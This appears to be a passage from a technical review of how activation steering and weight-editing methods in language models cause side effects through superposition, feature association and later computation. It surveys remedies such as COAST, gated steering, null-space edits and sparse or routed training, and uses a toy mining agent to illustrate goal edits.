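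In all three models, a single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers also explained about 64% of the variance in the side effects. Steering that increased initiative tended to produce deeper explanations, more step-by-step help and fewer concise answers. The side effects varied along the equivalent of fewer than five independent dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled the results. Chance overlaps among some fifty directions should produce side effects more like the shuffled results.

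Association doesn't fully explain this pattern either. In ratings of ordinary, unsteered answers, the largest pattern explained only about 9% of the variance, so these behaviours don't normally rise and fall together so strongly. Answer length accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. Prompts that ask for initiative or for examples may also invite fuller answers, which would give the steering directions a shared component, as Pan and colleagues' four value directions had. But about half of the significant side effects hardly changed when the researchers removed the main pattern, so they need another explanation.

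### Side effects that run one way

In some pairs of behaviours, steering each one had a significant effect on the other. In 18% to 26% of these pairs, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, when Ong and colleagues steered the smaller Gemma model to be more thorough, it disclosed its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose its uncertainty made it less thorough.

No symmetric measure of overlap can predict asymmetric interference, because the cosine between two directions is the same in either order. Such interference can arise if later layers read a behaviour along a different direction from the one that steers it. Suppose the steering directions for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which don't overlap, and later layers read thoroughness along (1, −0.3) and uncertainty along (0.3, 1). Steering thoroughness by 1 then raises the readout of uncertainty by 0.3,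 while steering uncertainty by 1 lowers the readout of thoroughness by 0.3. Each readout still responds at full strength to its own steering direction.

Computation after the edit could explain the side effects more simply than superposition. A thorough answer naturally covers what is uncertain, but an answer that focuses on uncertainty may have less detail about everything else.

Similarity between steering directions generally predicted side effects poorly. Ong and colleagues fitted the relationship on some behaviours and tested how much of the variation it explained in others. Plain cosine similarity explained 6% in the smaller Gemma model, 1% in the larger one and 19% in Qwen. Whitening the directions first, as methods for editing stored facts do with keys, raised the figure to at most 23% in the Gemma models but lowered it in Qwen. Removing the component that the steering directions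 had most in common reduced Qwen's figure from 19% to 3%, so much of the apparent evidence there for overlap between particular pairs reflected something all the directions shared.

Ong and colleagues also cite work on personality traits, which continued to interfere with each other after researchers made their steering directions perpendicular. This is consistent with the finding that cancelling the overlap between value directions helped only modestly. These results show that an editor can't judge the risk of side effects by comparing steering directions, but they don't rule out superposition as an important cause. A behaviour such as initiative probably involves many features, and the cosine between two averages measures the overlap of those features only roughly.

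### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues made better predictions by following each edit through the model. Their method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers per model and no steered ones:

1. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe, rⱼ, to predict its rating from the activations four or five layers after the steering layer.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer.
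3. Multiply the steering direction for behaviour i, vᵢ, by W to estimate how the edit will look in the later layer, then take the dot product with the probe:

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

A positive forecast means that steering behaviour i should increase behaviour j. The researchers tested the method on the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that their probes could reliably detect. For the 10% of side effects with the largest forecasts, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

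The forecasts were less useful for predicting the size of side effects. How much a behaviour changed depended mainly on the behaviour itself, because some behaviours change easily whatever an editor steers. Which behaviour was affected explained 34–49% of the variation in size, while which behaviour was steered explained 5–15%. The rank correlation between forecast and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Measurement error would have limited even a perfect method to about 0.8 or 0.9.

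Without W, the rank correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.34, so what happens to an edit between the two layers seems to matter. This is consistent with later computation causing the side effects, but it isn't decisive. The researchers fitted W to ordinary answers, so W will link two features that merely occur together in those answers, even if the model doesn't compute one from the other.

The method's partial success is also evidence that these edits kept the activations near their normal range, because a linear map learned from normal activations would probably fail far outside that range. The ratings also changed almost in proportion to steering strength, whereas damage from abnormal activations should accelerate as steering gets stronger.

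### When an edit goes too far

Stronger edits may do harm in a different way, by pushing activations off the activation manifold, the small part of activation space that a model's activations fill on real text. Suppose a model stores the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, an editor can add a vector that points straight from one to the other. Halfway along, the activation is only 22% as far from the centre as any real day, and later layers were not trained on such points. If the editor followed the circle instead, the halfway point would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

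*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares these two routes on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. Straight-line steering produced patterns of answers far from any the model normally gives, while steering along the curve kept the patterns close to normal.

Another approach is to repair the activations after steering. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trained a separate network on a language model's normal activations and used it to move steered activations back towards them. This gave a better balance between fluency and how strongly the text expressed the intended concept. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes most of the loss of abilities to activations moving away from their normal range, but this is an assumption of its mathematical model, not an experimental result.

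Superposition may also contribute to this kind of damage. A very strong edit can push thousands of small readouts past their thresholds at once, and activations that appear to contain thousands of extra features are abnormal. Moving the activations back towards normal should also remove the false features, so the improvement in fluency doesn't show which problem the repair solved.

Changes in behaviour and losses of general ability may have different causes. In control experiments, Raj found that the changes in behaviour depended on the learned directions rather than on disturbance in general, while the models tended to get worse at predicting ordinary text as the steering got stronger.

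### Crowded features

The best evidence for overlap comes from steering single features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, took 300 SAE features in each of four models, added each one at the last token of a text, and counted how many features in a later layer changed by more than a small amount.

Duan then tried to predict this count from properties that researchers can measure without steering. One was crowding, the average absolute overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbours. Others were how often the feature is active together with other features and how strongly it directly affects the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual counts when the prediction uses only geometric properties, such as crowding, and when it uses every property except how strongly the feature is normally active.

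| Model | Geometry alone | All properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia and Llama, the feature's direct effect on the next word was a better predictor (0.39 and 0.46). Duan concludes that the method of prediction carries over between models but that no single mechanism does. The models also had different kinds of SAE, which could explain some of the differences.

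Khan and colleagues linked crowding to how easily a feature can be steered, and suggested that crowding might also predict side effects. It does in GPT-2, though the practical benefit was modest. Duan used geometry to pick 32 features that should have few side effects and 32 that should have many. On new texts, the first group changed 3.49 later features per unit of change in the model's output, compared with 4.01 for the second. This 13% difference was not statistically significant after the strictest correction.

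Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can split one of the network's features into several. The neighbours of a crowded feature may therefore be close because they mean nearly the same thing, not by chance. If so, changing them together would be a result of association rather than superposition.

Reducing overlap is a more direct test of whether it causes side effects. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, inserted an SAE with about 65,000 features into the middle of Gemma-2-2B, so that later layers received only its reconstruction. They trained the SAE with a penalty for overlapping features, then trained the rest of the model to work with it. To test edits, they took school mathematics problems about a man and replaced the feature for his name with the feature for another name. Over 3,960 edits, the new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the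 time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty.

Less overlap therefore made the intended change more reliable, but the evidence about collateral damage is weaker. The models solved the problems about equally well at every penalty, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on a person's name anyway. Two broader measures compared the wording of the edited and unedited answers and the features active in each. Both improved slightly under the strongest penalty, but under the two weaker penalties both were worse than with no penalty, even though overlap had fallen. If overlap were the main cause of the unwanted changes, every reduction should have helped.

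### Interference that normal inputs hide

Overlap can also create accidental connections between layers. If one layer writes feature i along a direction that overlaps with the one a later layer reads for feature j, feature i will affect feature j whether or not this helps the network. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights. They define them either as the difference between the actual connections and those the network would have with unlimited room, or as connections that don't improve the network's predictions. In a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some accidental connections were as strong as useful ones, so a researcher couldn't separate them by strength alone.

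In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found interference weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, and estimated how much each connection affects the model's predictions.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The right continuation after the fragment "IN" is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only do harm, though it has very little effect because other connections suppress "utions".

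When the researchers removed the 70% of connections with the least effect, the model's loss rose by about 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, which lowered that probability by about 7%. Not all of the removed connections were interference weights, since almost half of a random sample of connections helped the model on average, if only slightly. Within each type, the most influential helpful connection had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

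Interference that does so little on normal inputs might still matter after an edit, but this is an inference, because neither Olah and colleagues nor Turner and colleagues tested edits to a goal or a behaviour. A connection can have almost no effect on ordinary text because the features it joins are rarely active together, or because other connections cancel it. Steering can change both conditions. If someone added the direction for "IN" after a different fragment, it would still push towards "utions", but the activity that normally cancels that push might be absent.

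Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that helps estimate the size of this change. Their "effective interference" multiplies the overlap between two features by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. Suppose two unrelated features have an overlap of 0.3, and each is active at strength 1 on 1% of inputs. They are active together on one input in 10,000, so their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.0001 × 1, or 0.00003. If an editor adds one of them to every input at strength 5, they are active together on 1% of inputs, and their effective interference rises to about 0.3 × 0.01 × 5, or 0.015, which is 500 times as much.

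The two researchers also found that the total overlap between SAE features rose during training while effective interference fell from its peak. Training mainly separated features that were active together and left other overlaps in place. Their measure describes how features combine when an SAE reconstructs activations, so it isn't direct evidence of harm to a model. But if language models learn in a similar way, they will have little protection against the new combinations of features that a goal edit can produce.

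Ong and colleagues' results with random directions are evidence against a large amount of hidden interference at moderate strengths. A random direction should also activate accidental connections, yet the ratings hardly changed. However, the ratings were of individual answers, and an edited goal would influence an agent through a long series of unfamiliar situations.

Olah and colleagues think that alignment researchers can probably ignore interference weights when they study what a model has learned, though they aren't fully convinced. They also mention the hypothesis that these weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network fail. If that is right, a goal edit might accidentally trigger the same weaknesses.

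### Overlap that the network uses

Some overlap is useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs between unrelated features, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which can share space because they rarely occur together. In structural interference, the overlap reflects a real relationship between the features.

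Their example is a network that stores rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails as opposite directions at right angles to that plane. Any two hand signs overlap by −0.5, and heads and tails overlap by −1. The hand signs don't overlap with heads or tails.

When five features share three dimensions, each feature's squared overlaps with the others must sum to at least 5/3 − 1, or about 0.67, on average. In this arrangement the average is 0.7, close to the minimum, even though only related features overlap. The shortage of dimensions determines the minimum amount of overlap, but not which features overlap. Superposition and association can therefore both cause the same side effect.

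*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found useful overlaps between features in small networks trained on real text. Each network received a list showing which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage, compressed it into a few hundred to a thousand dimensions, and tried to recover it. Toy networks with unrelated features have to filter out interference, but in these networks interference often helped. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so when a passage contained both words, "December" strengthened the signal for "Christmas". If all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

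The network depended on such support for some words. It could hardly recover "Beatles" when that was the only word in the list, and the surrounding words improved its recovery in 81% of the passages that contained it. A threshold kept the network from detecting "Beatles" in every passage about similar music. The networks used this kind of overlap more when they had fewer dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, as it often does in language models.

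This kind of overlap can make even a precise edit harmful. Suppose the miner's network uses its coal feature to help recognise furnaces, because the two usually appear together. If an engineer ablates the coal feature to stop the miner from wanting coal, the furnace signal may become too weak to pass its threshold, even when a furnace is in front of the miner. Superposition is partly responsible, because with enough room the network could have given furnaces their own direction. But the overlap exists because the association was useful, and an edit that only removed it would also remove the help it gives in recognising furnaces.

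Features can also have similar directions when there is plenty of room. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to work out the direction from one American city to another. It learned each city's coordinates, so the cities formed a map inside the network, even though the training data gave no two cities a special connection. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept the coordinates and replaced everything else, over 90% of the dimensions, with its average. Removing only the coordinates reduced accuracy to 22%.

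Goals might also be different values of one shared quantity rather than separate features, as the three keys seemed to be in the Heist maze network. If the miner stores coal and iron as two values of a single quantity that represents what to seek next, an edit that changes one may change the other, however many dimensions the network has.

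## Can the side effects be prevented?

Several methods reduce the side effects of an edit, but none prevents them altogether. An editor can pick a less harmful direction, change the network only where the change is needed, or design a weight edit to avoid disturbing what the weights already store. Developers can also train a network to have less overlap. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on refusals, toxicity, truthfulness and facts, so their effects on goal edits are largely inferred.

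### Choosing a less harmful direction

Most steering methods assume that shifts of equal length do equal harm, whatever their direction. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* drops this assumption. Its method, COAST, first fixes how closely the edited activation must line up with the target. It then searches the many activations that meet this requirement for the one that disturbs other features least.

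Let h be the original activation and d the target direction, both scaled to length 1. COAST looks for a new activation x, also of length 1, whose overlap with d is a chosen number α. Among all such activations, it tries to minimise

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h).

The matrix Σ, which the researchers estimate from 100,000 tokens of ordinary web text, measures how far activations normally extend in each direction. A shift along a direction the model uses often and strongly therefore incurs a larger penalty than the same shift along one it seldom uses.

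Suppose the miner's activation is (0, 1, 0), the iron direction is (1, 0, 0) and the lava direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so iron and lava overlap by 0.6. The editor wants an alignment of 0.6 with iron. Rotating the activation directly towards iron gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and raises the lava readout from 0 to 0.36. The activation (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) is equally well aligned with iron and leaves the lava readout at 0. COAST would produce this activation if Σ gave weight only to lava. But the shift is 30% longer than with the direct rotation, and a feature along the third axis would change by 0.45. The inverse-matrix correction for value directions had the same drawback.

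The paper proves that if features pointed evenly in all directions, no choice of x would beat the straight rotation, called Slerp. It also proves that Slerp is best for an editor who wants to limit the worst case and knows only that the other features are nearly perpendicular to the target. COAST can therefore help only where features cluster or occur together. It can't reduce the interference that remains in a crowded network whose features are already spread as evenly as possible.

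The researchers tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of 100 questions each. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. This supports the prediction less than the size of the correlation suggests, because the data points were two steering methods at a range of strengths. Stronger steering raises the predicted damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure that grows with steering strength would correlate strongly with accuracy.

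When COAST and plain addition steered equally effectively, COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher. Slerp did nearly as well as COAST, with accuracies averaged over all strengths differing by at most 0.33 points in any of the four models. Both methods keep the activation at its original length and require less change at tokens whose activations are nearly perpendicular to the target. Plain addition does neither, so these two properties probably account for most of the improvement, with the weighting by Σ adding little. COAST might do better than it did in this test, where it took only one step from Slerp's answer towards the best one.

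COAST addresses both chance overlap and association, since both affect Σ, and keeping the length constant may help avoid abnormal activations. COAST can't prevent side effects that arise from later computation. The steering test was on refusals, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a goal.

### Editing only where the edit is needed

A steering vector normally acts on every token, including those that have nothing to do with the target. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) add a gate to each steered layer in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh for every token, and the edited activation is

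(1 − gate) × original activation + gate × steered activation.

If full steering would shift the lava readout by 0.4, a gate of 0.05 reduces the shift to 0.02.

To train a gate, the researchers collect texts with the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic comments, and a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. They average each text's activations at the layer and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. The gate is the classifier's estimate of how likely a token is to belong with the unwanted texts. This adds very little computation. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that adding gates to steering methods improved the balance between reducing toxicity and preserving performance, and that the gated methods also beat three earlier selective steering methods.

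Gating should help most with combinations of features that rarely occur in training. Earlier, adding a feature at strength 5 to every input raised its effective interference with an unrelated feature 500-fold. A gate that opened only on the 1% of inputs where the added feature normally occurs would limit the increase to fivefold.

The gate is a linear readout followed by a soft threshold, so cross-talk from other features can open it when the target is absent or close it when the target is present. In the SteerScope benchmark, even A-PSR, which adjusts its strength for every token, did not beat a tailored prompt on both effect and side effects.

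Whether a gate would help with the miner depends on the form of its goal. If a separate drive makes the miner approach black seams, a gate could open at seams and stay shut elsewhere. If a single target guides every step, the gate would have to stay open all the time, which would make the edit the same as ordinary steering.

An editor can also limit an edit to certain parts of the network. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn a steering direction v into small permanent changes to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each component gets a rank-one edit with three ingredients:

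- Its output lies along v, so the component's own output changes in no other direction.
- It responds to the inputs for which the component already writes along v.
- Its strength depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's average output.

If the absolute value of g is below a threshold, the component gets no edit. Otherwise the edit's strength is the amount by which that value exceeds the threshold, multiplied by a scale factor, with the same sign as g. With a threshold of 0.1 and a scale factor of 20, a component with g = 0.3 gets strength 4, one with g = −0.15 gets −1, and one with g = 0.05 gets no edit.

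Sun and colleagues compared these edits with three steering methods at equal performance on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. Their method beat the best of the three by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. They mostly used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but also ran the method on models with 70 billion.

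The edits for refusals and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, whereas those for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons in many layers. Like reasoning length, a goal may involve many components, since OLMo's record of a client's goal was spread over many attention heads.

Component-level editing doesn't require a list of what to protect. It reduces damage on inputs unrelated to the target, but whenever an edited component responds, it still writes along v and shifts every feature that overlaps with v.

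### Keeping weight edits away from stored content

ROME is designed to disturb other stored facts as little as possible, while AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to leave a chosen set of facts unchanged. Suppose a layer has keys with three entries, and the editor wants to protect the values it returns for (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Both keys have zero as their third entry, so the editor can change the value for a new key, (1, 1, 1), by making the change depend only on that entry. The new key then gets the whole change and the protected keys get none, however large the change is.

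The unused directions form the null space of the protected keys. Fang and colleagues collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, find the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and restrict the edit to those directions. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% for the older method MEMIT. It also kept more of its answers about closely related subjects than it did with MEMIT, but its score on those subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

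The room for such edits shrinks as the list of protected content grows, because every protected key that points in a new direction uses up one dimension. In the example, protecting (2, 0, 1) as well would leave no room. A hundred thousand keys far outnumber the dimensions of a layer, and Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that real keys typically extend in every available direction. Superposition limits lossless editing in this way whichever projection is used.

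AlphaEdit gets around the problem by treating a direction as unused if the squared extents of the keys along it sum to less than 0.01. Part of every edit therefore affects protected facts. Suppose the third protected key is (2, 0, 0.1). Along one direction close to the third axis, the sum is then about 0.007, so AlphaEdit would treat that direction as unused. Editing (1, 1, 1) along it would shift the third key's value by about 7% of the size of the edit. A hundred similar edits in the same direction would shift that value by almost seven times the size of one edit.

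Liu and colleagues measured this leakage in Llama-3-8B over 2,000 edits. The leakage grew steadily and often exceeded MEMIT's, which has no null-space restriction. Their method, BetaEdit, brings back a penalty for disturbing protected facts. It also adds each edited fact to the protected set and recalculates the free directions every 1,000 edits. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave the new answer when the researchers made the edits one at a time.

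| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99% | 87% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 97% | 89% | 73% |

With BetaEdit, the model still scored 57.4 on MMLU after 10,000 edits, whereas removing either of the method's two additions lowered the score to 10. But the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. Strengthening the penalty doesn't remove the trade-off, because the edits no longer worked properly when the penalty was very strong.

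Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the AlphaEdit experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, making the edits in batches of 100. They confirmed the main results for up to about 3,000 edits. By 5,000, all four models they tested had dropped to around 49% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that the null space may have filled up. But GPT-J was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain and which may be a measurement error. If the recovery is real, a full null space can't be the whole explanation.

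The method also failed on two models with different designs, Phi-3 and Gemma-2. In Gemma-2, a later step rescales the output of each MLP, so a change that preserves protected values in the edited matrix may still alter them after rescaling.

Other successors handle the growing list differently. *EvoEdit* (2025) updates the null space as edits accumulate. *LOKI* (2026) needs no list of facts, because it finds input directions that don't affect the layer's output and makes its edits there. These include every direction the stored keys don't use, provided the keys have not changed much since training. They may also include some directions that the keys do use but that don't currently affect the output. An edit along one of those would make it start to affect the output.

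These methods address interference between stored items, and they have been tested only on facts. Editing a goal would add two difficulties. First, a null-space edit protects everything a layer returns for each key on a list. If the miner's layer uses the same key, "in a cave with coal ahead", to retrieve both its interest in coal and its way of digging, protecting the digging also protects the interest in coal, so the editor can't change the goal there. Taking the key off the list would allow the change but leave the digging unprotected.

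The second difficulty, which ROME shares, is that a goal may have no key of its own. BetaEdit works well when each edit has a distinct subject, such as the name of a landmark. Liu and colleagues also tried attaching edits to the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with protection for earlier edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer for only 54.7% of 300 facts, and after 2,000 edits the model had collapsed. A goal edit that had to work in every context would need a shared key like this.

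### Why protecting the average can miss rare behaviour

COAST and AlphaEdit both estimate what matters from a sample of ordinary text, which gives little weight to rare behaviour. In COAST, the penalty for disturbing a feature depends on the product of how often the feature is active, the square of its usual strength and the square of the shift. Suppose walking is active on one token in ten and avoiding lava on one in 10,000, both at the same strength. A shift in lava avoidance would then get the same penalty as a shift one thirty-second the size in walking. A feature active on one token in a million would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample of 100,000 tokens.

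Both methods may even push damage towards rare behaviour, because they look for directions that the sample hardly uses, and rarely active features are likely to lie in those directions. COAST carries a further risk because these are also the low-variance directions that Ren and colleagues blamed for the collapse of edited models.

Average accuracy would not reveal such damage. If an edit made the miner walk into lava whenever it saw any, it would still act correctly on 9,999 steps out of 10,000. For an AI agent, the rare cases might include an instruction to delete evidence or a request from its operators to stop. Web text and Wikipedia facts contain few examples of how an agent should act in those situations.

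Suresh and Hariharan tested a behaviour outside AlphaEdit's list, the ability to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that sound unsafe. Llama-3-8B's score held steady for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its scores for knowledge and reading comprehension collapsed over the same range, so this ability was not especially vulnerable. But the result shows that a list of facts gives no lasting protection to behaviour outside it.

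An editor can deliberately add rare cases to the set being protected. COAST allows extra weight for chosen features, DSAS accepts any control set, and AlphaEdit could protect keys drawn from dangerous situations as well as those drawn from Wikipedia. But someone must think of these cases beforehand. Even then, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out, the editor estimates the free directions from a finite sample of keys, so the protection is only approximate. Each added case also leaves less room for the edit.

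### Building models with less overlap

Developers could avoid the need for a list by training models whose concepts overlap less from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

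The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they deleted as much of the model as they could without ruining its performance. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings had nine connections. Its four main components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, few enough for an editor to check by hand what else changing one of them might affect. Components in other circuits had more connections, such as the six channels that count open brackets, which had 283.

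Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers have not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Some overlap also remains, especially in harder tasks, and Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network.

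A sparse model could still guide edits to an ordinary one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between it and a four-layer ordinary model. They then changed one channel in the sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary model. In one test, this made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In another, a translated edit had a weaker effect on whether the model ended a line with a colon. They measured only the intended change, so we don't know whether a translated edit has fewer side effects than a steering vector. They have not tried the method on goals, though they propose training a bridged model on a narrow set of behaviours such as deception or goal-seeking.

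Sparse weights reduce chance overlap and the accidental connections it creates. They don't reduce structural coupling, but an engineer could at least see the structural connections before making an edit.

### Deciding where training puts a goal

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to control where a network learns something. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments according to the example, so that chosen data can change only a chosen region of the network. Developers could let everything the miner learns about wanting coal change one region and everything it learns about digging change the others. One experiment used the method on a reinforcement learning agent to keep the parts responsible for different behaviours in separate modules, which is closer to editing a goal than anything tried with the other remedies.

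Routing would help most with goals that training would otherwise scatter through the weights. It doesn't stop features from overlapping in the residual stream, where the regions still share dimensions. It also requires labels rather than a list of what to protect, because someone has to decide which training examples are about the goal and which are about skills, and some are about both, such as an episode in which the miner digs for coal. Like steering during training, routing can't help an agent that has already been trained.

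Parameter decomposition splits a trained model's weight matrices into many simple pieces, each of which matters on only some inputs. An editor can then change one piece. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the researchers looked for pieces that help a language model predict emoticons. They found four candidates in one layer and rewrote one by hand so that the model would predict a surprised face every time. They measured side effects by how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each place where the piece mattered, and on text where it didn't matter at all. For comparison, they used LoRA to train a second copy of the model to produce surprised faces.

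Decomposing a network doesn't change it, so the network loses no ability, but any overlap remains. The benefit depends on whether the pieces match the units the network uses. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) provides a way to check this. The researchers pick a set of SAE features, edit the pieces that affect those features most, and measure across a million tokens how much of the resulting change falls on the chosen features. They then divide this by the result for randomly chosen pieces, so a ratio of 1 means the decomposition didn't help aim the edit.

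The same check would work for a goal if researchers knew which features and pieces belonged to it. Emoticons appear in the text, so it is easy to see which pieces affect them. But a miner that wants coal and a miner that wants iron may take the same steps for most of a journey, so researchers would have to follow them over many steps to find the pieces that make them act differently.
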